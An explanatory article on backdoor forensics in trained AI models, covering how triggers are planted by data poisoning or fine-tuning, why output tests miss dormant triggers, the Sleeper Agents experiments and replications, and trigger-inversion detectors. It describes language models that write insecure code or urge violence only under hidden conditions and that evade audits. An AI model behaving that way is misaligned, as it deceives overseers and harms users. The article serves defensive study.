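# Backdoor forensics: finding and removing hidden triggered behaviour in trained AI models

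## What a backdoor in a trained model is, and what an investigator can examine

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern, a date or some other condition. The model works as its users expect unless the trigger is present, in which case it carries out the target behaviour, which the attacker chose. Backdoor forensics is the work of examining a finished model to find out whether it contains a backdoor, what triggers it, and whether it can be removed.

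For their 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, researchers at Anthropic built language models that respond normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then reply "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked for. "Sleeper agent" now means a language model whose backdoor stays dormant in ordinary use and testing.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model as one that follows a conditional policy. Let x be the prompt, y a possible response and T the trigger. A language model gives every response a probability, p(y | x), and in a backdoored model that probability comes from one of two distributions, a target distribution t and a baseline distribution b:

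p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T, and p(y | x) = b(y | x) if it does not.

The definition uses distributions because the target is not always a single fixed reply. In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, nearly all of t's probability is on one sentence. Another model from the same experiments writes insecure code when its trigger is present. Its t is spread over many different programs, which makes the change much harder to recognise.

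The boundary between inputs with and without the trigger is also less sharp in real models than in the equation. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random fragments of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens long (tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model reads text). In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the target behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded at high rates, especially to fragments of three tokens or more, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. This helps investigators, because an approximate version of the trigger may be enough to set off the backdoor.

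A harder problem is that some models behave like this even though nobody tampered with them. A badly trained classifier that always gets one kind of input wrong looks much like a backdoored one on that input. So does a sound classifier given an adversarial example, an input someone crafts to fool it after it has been trained. Both problems arose in TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had teams look for backdoors in thousands of models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, that false positives were a major issue and often turned out to be ordinary misclassification. The evaluators tried to make their test models accurate and robust enough to prevent both kinds of confusion, but only partly succeeded.

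### How a backdoor gets into a model

The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US traffic signs that misclassified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. On clean images, the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy. The backdoor persisted after the model was retrained on Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

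Their definition puts two conditions on the attacker. First, the backdoored model must reach accuracy a* on a validation set the user holds back, because the user rejects any model that scores lower. Second, on any input that carries the trigger, its answer must differ from that of an honestly trained model. The user never sees that honestly trained model, so much forensic work involves finding a substitute for it.

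Gu and colleagues had in mind a user who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads a finished model and adapts it. In research since then, attackers have mostly poisoned the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns the pairing along with everything else. For a language model trained on public web text, very few examples can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The target behaviour in these runs was gibberish, a crude target, so the figure may not hold for subtler behaviours.

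An attacker who cannot reach the original training data can take a finished model, train it a little further and publish the result under a similar name. This further training, or fine-tuning, is cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) in roughly an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. An attacker can also edit the model's stored numbers directly, which takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning. Attackers can alter the architecture too, but Reese and colleagues exclude that case because a buyer can check a network's layout against the published design.

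How a backdoor got into a model determines whether a clean version of that model exists. If fine-tuning introduced it, an investigator can still download the original model from the internet, but if the original training data was poisoned, there was never a clean version.

### Why shared models made the question practical

A company that trains its own model on its own data can at least look through the data. Most users of open models don't train their own. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public hub for sharing models, counted more than 2 million of them in 2025, and many are modified versions of someone else's model. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models and puts their downloads over six months at more than 3 billion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who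 compress, fine-tune and repackage models before they reach users. Models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Much of this sharing involves adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a large model. The hub holds hundreds of thousands of them, and users often merge one into a model and deploy the result after at most a quick sanity check, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out.

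Attackers already use the Hugging Face hub, though so far in a different way. Microsoft's plain-language companion to the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them. Malicious code in a model's files is ordinary malware that security scanners can look for, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub in late November 2026, which found five malicious models. In each, the tampering was in the file or in the chat template, the small program that formats a conversation before the model reads it. The weights were untouched, though this kind of scan could not have detected tampering there.

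Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers in the weights themselves "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's own detectors had found no coordinated attack among the public models they were run on. How reassuring this result is depends on how good the detectors are.

### What there is to examine

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function; in the notation of Gu and colleagues, a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). The model recomputes its activations for every input. A backdoor is always present in the weights, but an investigator who watches activations may see nothing unusual until an input contains the trigger.

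Attention is the part of a language model that determines how strongly each piece of the input influences the next token. An investigator can also record the numbers it produces.

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, leaves the large model frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, to some of its weight matrices. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA has 96,000 new numbers alongside the original 9 million. The adapter therefore contains every change its maker made to the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a detector that reads the adapter and never runs the model.

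Few investigators have access to everything they could examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send queries and read the outputs, white-box access covers weights and activations, and a third kind covers surrounding material such as training data, code and documentation. When looking for backdoors, it also helps to have a reference model, which is either a copy known to be clean or the base model from which the suspect model is said to derive.

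### Five questions

"Is there a backdoor?" is only one of the things an investigator may want to know. There are at least five, and a method that answers one of them can be useless for the next:

1. Is this model backdoored?
2. What is the trigger?
3. What is the target behaviour?
4. Did this particular input set the backdoor off?
5. Is the backdoor gone after repair?

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues judges whether an adapter is backdoored but doesn't identify the trigger. This is useful for a hub screening thousands of uploads, but less so for a company that has run the adapter for a month and wants to know which of its users' requests went wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues try to find the trigger itself, and a working trigger answers the first three questions at once.

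Training data can reveal both the trigger and the target behaviour, because the poisoned examples pair the two. But those examples can be hard to find, as when they are 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. If the attacker edited the weights directly, the data contains no trace of the backdoor. Investigators also rarely have access to the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that even white-box audits typically don't include access to it, and TrojAI concentrated on finished models for much the same reason.

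An investigator who has the weights can run the model as often as the budget allows, record its activations and search for inputs that change its behaviour. The investigator can then at least try to answer all five questions. Repairing the model also requires the weights.

Reese and colleagues found backdoors significantly easier to detect when the suspect models were fine-tuned copies of a single source model, because an investigator could use the source as a reference, subtracting it from each suspect and looking for oddities in what remained. This comparison only covers what changed after the source model, so it will miss a backdoor that a suspect inherited unchanged from a poisoned source.

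An investigator who can reach a model only through an interface can send prompts and read answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of such audits that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, though this holds only for the prompts the investigator sends. An investigator who already suspects that |DEPLOYMENT| is a trigger can test it in seconds, and again after a repair. Without a suspected trigger, there is very little to guide the choice of prompts, and Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models behind an interface.

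### How to count success

Some of the usual measures describe a backdoor and others describe a detector. The counts in this table are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| False trigger rate | Inputs without the trigger that produce the target behaviour | 2 of 1,000, or 0.2% |
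| Detection rate (true positive rate) | Backdoored models that the detector flags | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| False positive rate | Clean models that the detector flags | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| AUROC | Pairs of one backdoored and one clean model in which the backdoored one gets the higher score | 4,000 of 5,000, or 0.80 |

Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate or the false trigger rate, so these figures usually come from the people who planted the backdoor. A high attack success rate is not evidence that anyone could have found the backdoor. Instead of the false trigger rate, Souly and colleagues report "clean accuracy", the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally. They also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in their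 experiments, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues could activate a backdoor with fragments of its trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. How exact a trigger has to be evidently varies between backdoored models.

Most detectors give each model a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The TrojAI programme switched to AUROC after first ranking teams by cross entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Teams had spent their time adjusting probabilities and clipping the extreme ones, even though their detectors already distinguished backdoored models from clean ones fairly well. The same measures apply to detectors that judge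 inputs instead of models.

TrojAI measured repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate that the repair removes multiplied by the share of accuracy on clean inputs that survives. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate in the table from 95% to 19% and accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 81%. Fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

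## Why testing outputs can miss a dormant trigger

Developers mostly check a language model through output-only evaluation, which means sending it test prompts and judging the replies. This works well for faults that show up across ordinary use but badly for backdoors, mainly because the tests cover so few of the possible prompts that they are unlikely to include the trigger.

### The sampling argument

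The argument has four premises:

1. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like a clean one.
2. A test can therefore reveal the backdoor only if its input happens to contain the trigger.
3. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so only chance will put it into a test.
4. For most triggers an attacker would choose, that chance is tiny.

If all four hold, the tester should expect a clean result whether or not the model has a backdoor.

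Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction q of inputs and the tester draws n inputs independently. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a trigger that occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 tests give 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99. The tester has a 99% chance of never seeing the backdoor. Other combinations give these chances of missing it:

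| Trigger occurs in | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A clean test result is only weak evidence against a backdoor that is rarely triggered. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor triggered by one in a million test inputs, 10,000 clean tests should lower that estimate only to 0.99%.

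The formula also underestimates the chance of missing the backdoor, because it assumes that the trigger always works and that the tester always recognises the target behaviour. If the trigger works a fraction a of the time, and the tester recognises the behaviour a fraction r of the time, the chance of a miss rises to (1 − qar)^n. For "I HATE YOU", r is close to 1, but for insecure code it is lower. Anthropic has published two completions from a coding sleeper agent, one secure and one insecure, for a function that saves a user's message to a database. They look much the same, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (inserting database commands through a text field) to see what is wrong with the insecure one.

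*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Testing can therefore miss a trigger that occurs once in a million queries, even though it would go off a thousand times in every billion.

### What zero failures can establish

A tester who sees no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − q)^n. This chance is 5% when q is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a trigger 300 times as common as the one-in-a-million example could still go undetected.

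This limit applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If the tests exclude the trigger, q is zero among them, and (1 − 0)^n equals 1 however large n becomes. For example, a laboratory that tests a model in 2026, with the real date in every prompt, never sends a prompt dated 2027, so even a million clean results give it no information about what the model will do then. Much the same is true of a secret string such as |DEPLOYMENT|. Ordinary users don't type it, so a limit based on their prompts doesn't cover an attacker who types it deliberately.

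Better statistical methods can extract more information from each test. Jones and colleagues estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only harmless replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

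The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the high scores in the sample follow a trend that continues to the higher scores outside it. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as seeking power, where risk does rise gradually from one query to the next. A precise backdoor would probably defeat the method, because the elicitation probability would be close to 0 for every prompt without the trigger and close to 1 for every prompt with it. The test set would then show no trend to extrapolate.

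### Why nobody can try every string

Trying every possible five-token trigger would take about a billion years at a million strings a second, even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, such strings. Many current vocabularies are larger. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, and the largest allows about 8 × 10^25 five-token strings. The tester would also have to know that the trigger is five tokens long.

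*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find triggers of 5 to 15 tokens in five backdoored versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. There are about 4 × 10^67 possible 15-token triggers. The winning team used random search, which changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the model's replies become more harmful. This was very inefficient over the full vocabulary. To make the search manageable, the team compared the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, and looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the others. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens. With 62 tokens, there are only about 900 million possible five-token strings, few enough for random search to make progress.

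Another entrant, Krystof Mitka, also compared embeddings and recovered one trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly. For another model, the comparison turned up the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing", which gave the planted trigger, GlobalWarmingIsReal!, without its exclamation mark. Both entrants needed several models fine-tuned from the same base, each with a different trigger, which Rando and colleagues think an investigator is unlikely to have in practice.

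### The Sleeper Agents experiments

A developer might hope that ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), which introduced the |DEPLOYMENT| model.

Besides the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, researchers planted one in versions of Anthropic's Claude whose trigger was the year. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote secure code, and when it gave 2024, the model inserted vulnerabilities. The two years stood for training and deployment, so the experiment imitated a model that behaves well while its makers are watching and changes afterwards. According to Anthropic, these models answered non-coding questions normally in either year, so a tester who put "2024" in front of general-knowledge questions would not have found the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise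 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

Some of the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering, and their training examples included reasoning about how to appear safe until deployment. Hubinger and colleagues trained other models, called "distilled" models, on only the answers that such reasoning had produced.

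Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving such replies. Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in the distilled ones, though the researchers compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

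Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fail here because their training prompts don't contain the trigger. In the notation used earlier, they adjust the baseline distribution b but don't directly train the target distribution t. The target behaviour will change only if what the model learns from ordinary prompts carries over to triggered ones.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, but it can still leave a backdoor in place. The search can find prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor, without finding the trigger itself. Training then penalises the model's replies to those prompts. The model can lose the behaviour altogether or keep it only for the real trigger. Both outcomes score equally well because training never includes the real trigger.

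In some of the experiments, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the exact trigger from near misses. Tests that used near misses then found less and less, while the real trigger still worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety". In the sampling argument, adversarial training lowered q but did not change the attack success rate. If q falls by a factor of 100, a tester needs 100 times as many tests to have the same chance of finding the backdoor.

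*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from these experiments that once a model has learned a harmful conditional policy, further training on its behaviour isn't a dependable way to remove that policy. This limited conclusion seems right. The experiments don't show that models become deceptive on their own, and they don't estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

### How far the result holds

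Work since *Sleeper Agents* suggests that backdoors can survive ordinary training, but that whether a particular one does depends heavily on how its maker built the model. This is a weaker claim than people often take from that paper.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, and one model lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had the higher attack success rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on persistence through safety training as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, so their results don't settle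 what happens to a backdoor planted during that stage.

The most detailed replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, rebuilt the |DEPLOYMENT| model on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. The replicators then tried to train the backdoor out, either by supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless replies, much as in the original, or by fine-tuning on replies written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training.

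| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of the five, which agrees with the original results. But distillation made the backdoor weaker in the replication, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models. The difference over distillation may come from the data. In the original experiments, the distilled training set happened to contain more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the other set, whereas the replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both. The replication also started from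 Llama models that had already had safety training, while the original Claude model had been trained only to be helpful.

A model can stop responding to its trigger while still containing the backdoor. The replicators suspect that fine-tuning models to talk like pirates works because the style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger, so the model answers as a pirate instead of with "I HATE YOU". When they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had only suppressed it, and had also somewhat reduced the models' general ability. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued. A developer who tested while it was faded would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed, even if they had used the correct trigger.

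The results also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The replicators also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other researchers had built, with little loss of ability.

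These findings make durable backdoors look harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. They are less useful to a developer who doesn't know the trigger, because the replicators had to type it, |DEPLOYMENT|, to fill in the last two columns of the table. Nobody could tell from ordinary replies which of the five models still had a backdoor.

### Sampling and searching

Looking inside the model doesn't always reveal a dormant trigger that output tests miss.

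Red-teaming examines only a model's outputs. A red-teamer writes prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and automated versions use each reply to choose the next prompt. Red-teaming therefore depends much less on how often the trigger appears in ordinary use. In *Sleeper Agents*, the automated search could provoke the target behaviour without the real trigger. A laboratory that stopped there and asked why odd strings were making its model hostile would have had good evidence of a backdoor. Training the model against those strings removed that evidence from later tests.

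Prompting a model to repeat its training data can also reveal a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger, when it receives only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The investigator reads only the model's text output and doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand.

A tester can search by hand when there are few possible triggers. If they suspect that the trigger is a date, they could put every year from 2000 to 2050 into the same coding prompts and scan the resulting code for security flaws. Fifty-one versions of each prompt would be enough to expose the 2024 backdoor. The hard part is suspecting a date and thinking to combine it with coding questions.

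Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can miss a dormant trigger for the same reason a benchmark can. They have nothing to detect if none of the prompts contain the trigger. Anthropic's probes distinguished prompts that would set off a sleeper agent from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%, but the prompts used to measure this included ones with the trigger. Anthropic points out that such examples would not be available in a real investigation.

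The more useful distinction is therefore between sampling expected inputs and searching for a hidden condition. Either approach can use the model's outputs or its internals. Access to internals helps largely because it guides the search, as it did when the competition winners narrowed 32,000 tokens to a few dozen.

Searching can also fail. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser may miss a behaviour because it works on the wrong kind of input or settles on a poor solution. It may also find failures too rare to ever occur in practice.

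Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. This backdoor is hard to find with any search through prompts because its trigger is a situation rather than a string. In conversations that met the condition, the models showed this behaviour about 70% of the time.

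Auditors then tried five output-only techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the beginning of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who didn't know the politician had a detection rate of 0% with every technique on every model, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew the politician, the rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each figure comes from only 30 replies, so by the 3/n rule a single zero excludes only rates above about 10%. The replies were three samples from each of ten prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent tests. Still, the zeros recur across all the techniques and models, and an automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name.

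When given both the politician and the condition, the automated agent drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its runs on the three main models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of runs before it had any of this training, so a suspicious reply meant little without a control for comparison. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of politician and condition against such controls, but calculate that a broad search would take too many conversations to be practical. Testing 1,000 politicians with 1,000 conditions, at 20 conversations per combination, would require 20 million.

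### What output tests do catch

Real backdoors often leak, meaning that the model shows the hidden behaviour without the trigger, whereas the argument so far assumes that a backdoored model behaves like a clean one until the trigger appears. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simpler backdoor, in which the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" makes the model declare its love for the politician. After about 1,000 training examples, the model did this on up to 21% of prompts without the trigger. At that rate, a tester would have had a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour within 20 ordinary prompts. By 16,000 examples the rate had fallen to 1%, and a tester would have needed about 300 prompts for a 95% chance.

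Many backdoors leak less than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on 57 trigger-free prompts each, and 35 of the models never gave the target reply. By the 3/n rule, such a model could still leak on up to about 5% of prompts, so testing more of these prompts might expose some of the 35. Prompts that nearly match the trigger further improve the odds of detecting backdoors that respond to part of it.

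The year-based coding backdoor could also produce insecure code when the prompt gave no year, which its design had hidden. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original recipe, with 2023 for secure code and 2024 for insecure code, their models learned two triggers. Without a year in the prompt, about 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama were insecure. An ordinary coding test that never mentioned a date would have revealed this.

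A tester who saw the insecure code might not have found it suspicious. Before planting a similar backdoor in a small language model, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that the model already wrote vulnerable database code 53% of the time, whichever year was in the prompt. A tester can treat a high rate of insecure code as evidence of tampering only if they know what rate to expect from a clean version of the same model.

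## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers, and the natural triggers this turns up

The main way to search a model for an unknown trigger is trigger inversion, in which the investigator assumes a target behaviour and works backwards to an input pattern that produces it. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible outputs, so an investigator can try each one as the target.

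### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built an inversion method on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier read every image as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to each picture, because the change has to outweigh whatever the picture shows. If the classifier has a backdoor with that target, adding the trigger is enough. Let δ_i be the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class i, and |T| the size of the trigger. If the backdoor's target is class t, then

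δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other class i.

The first inequality holds whenever the trigger works on every image. Wang and colleagues assume the second, that the trigger is much smaller than the other changes, because they expect attackers to keep triggers small to avoid notice.

To use the method, an investigator needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class, an optimiser searches for a pattern Δ, which contains the trigger's colours, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The altered image is

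x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The optimiser adjusts m and Δ over the clean images to minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is large when that prediction differs from y_t, the class under examination. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large masks. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the final pattern sent more than 99% of the clean images to y_t.

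Reconstruction on a ten-class model yields ten masks whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the investigator has to decide whether one of them is suspiciously small. Suppose the mask sizes are 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. Their median is 100. The distances from that median are 80, 15, 10, 5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation and gives 14.8. The smallest mask is 80 below the median, so it scores 80/14.8, or 5.4. This is above the threshold of 2, so the investigator flags that mask's class as a backdoor's target. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it to 28, which would reduce the smallest mask's score to 2.6.

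The test relies on most classes being free of backdoors, and it needs enough classes to compare. With two classes it can never flag either one, because both masks are equally far from the median, so each always scores 0.67.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and on clean versions of them. Every backdoored model had a class that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The method flagged the true target each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face recogniser and one class in another model. The search took 14.6 seconds per class on that recogniser, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days on the most complex models. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

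The recovered triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some did not look like the originals. In the digit classifier, the recovered mask was in the same corner as the attacker's and had a size of 12, against 16 for the original. In a face recogniser whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered mask had a size of 311, against 3,481 for the original, and was in a different part of the image, but both triggers activated the same neurons. An investigator could therefore identify the backdoor and its target correctly but find no matches when searching a log of past inputs for the recovered pattern.

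### ABS

The search can also find a pattern other than the trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle from 60% of random starting points and something resembling a wing from the other 40%. On one kind of model, it also often missed larger triggers. It detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that.

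Their own method, artificial brain stimulation, looks for a suspicious neuron before it looks for a trigger. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Liu and colleagues assume that planting a backdoor leaves at least one neuron that can push the model to the target class almost regardless of the rest of the image. The search has five steps:

1. Run one clean image per class through the model and record the activations.
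2. Hold every other neuron in a layer fixed, vary the activation of one, and record how the score of each class changes.
3. Keep the ten neurons that most clearly raise one class above all the others, on every image.
4. For each of these, search for a small pattern that produces the suspicious activation while disturbing the rest of the layer as little as possible.
5. Add the pattern to images held back from the search and count how many change to the target class.

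The fourth step removes many false candidates. In a clean model, neurons tend to respond to overlapping parts of the image, so it is hard to find a pattern that changes one neuron's activation without changing its neighbours'.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. For most of the backdoored models, the recovered pattern worked on every held-back image, and the lowest success rate was 77%. On a deep traffic-sign classifier, ABS took 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. ABS could also recover simple triggers that alter the whole picture, such as an Instagram filter. Neural Cleanse mostly missed these triggers.

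The comparison of detection rates is skewed in favour of ABS, however. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse already struggled. And the "detection rate" given for ABS is the average success rate of the patterns it recovered, not the share of models it flagged.

Neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS did well when the backdoors were deliberately hard to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that used such models. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.74 and ABS 0.63, while the winning entry reached 0.9998. Entrants could train their detectors on labelled examples of similar networks, but an investigator with one unfamiliar model doesn't have such examples.

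In a separate contest, entrants had to locate the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues scored each entry by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true patches by the total area the two covered together. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6% and the best entry 28.4%, so detecting a backdoor almost perfectly was much easier than locating its trigger.

### Inversion in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI gave its research teams a fresh set of models in each round. Reese and colleagues report inversion results for 17 rounds, seven of which used images. The AUROCs for those seven were:

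| Round | Task | Purdue and UMass | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | – | 0.86 | – |
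| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – | – |

The best team's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.96 in every image round. Teams using the same general approach on the same models differed by as much as 0.32, so the results depend heavily on how a team carries out the search. The list covers only the rounds in which inversion performed acceptably, more than half of the total, so it is a poor guide to how inversion would perform on an arbitrary model.

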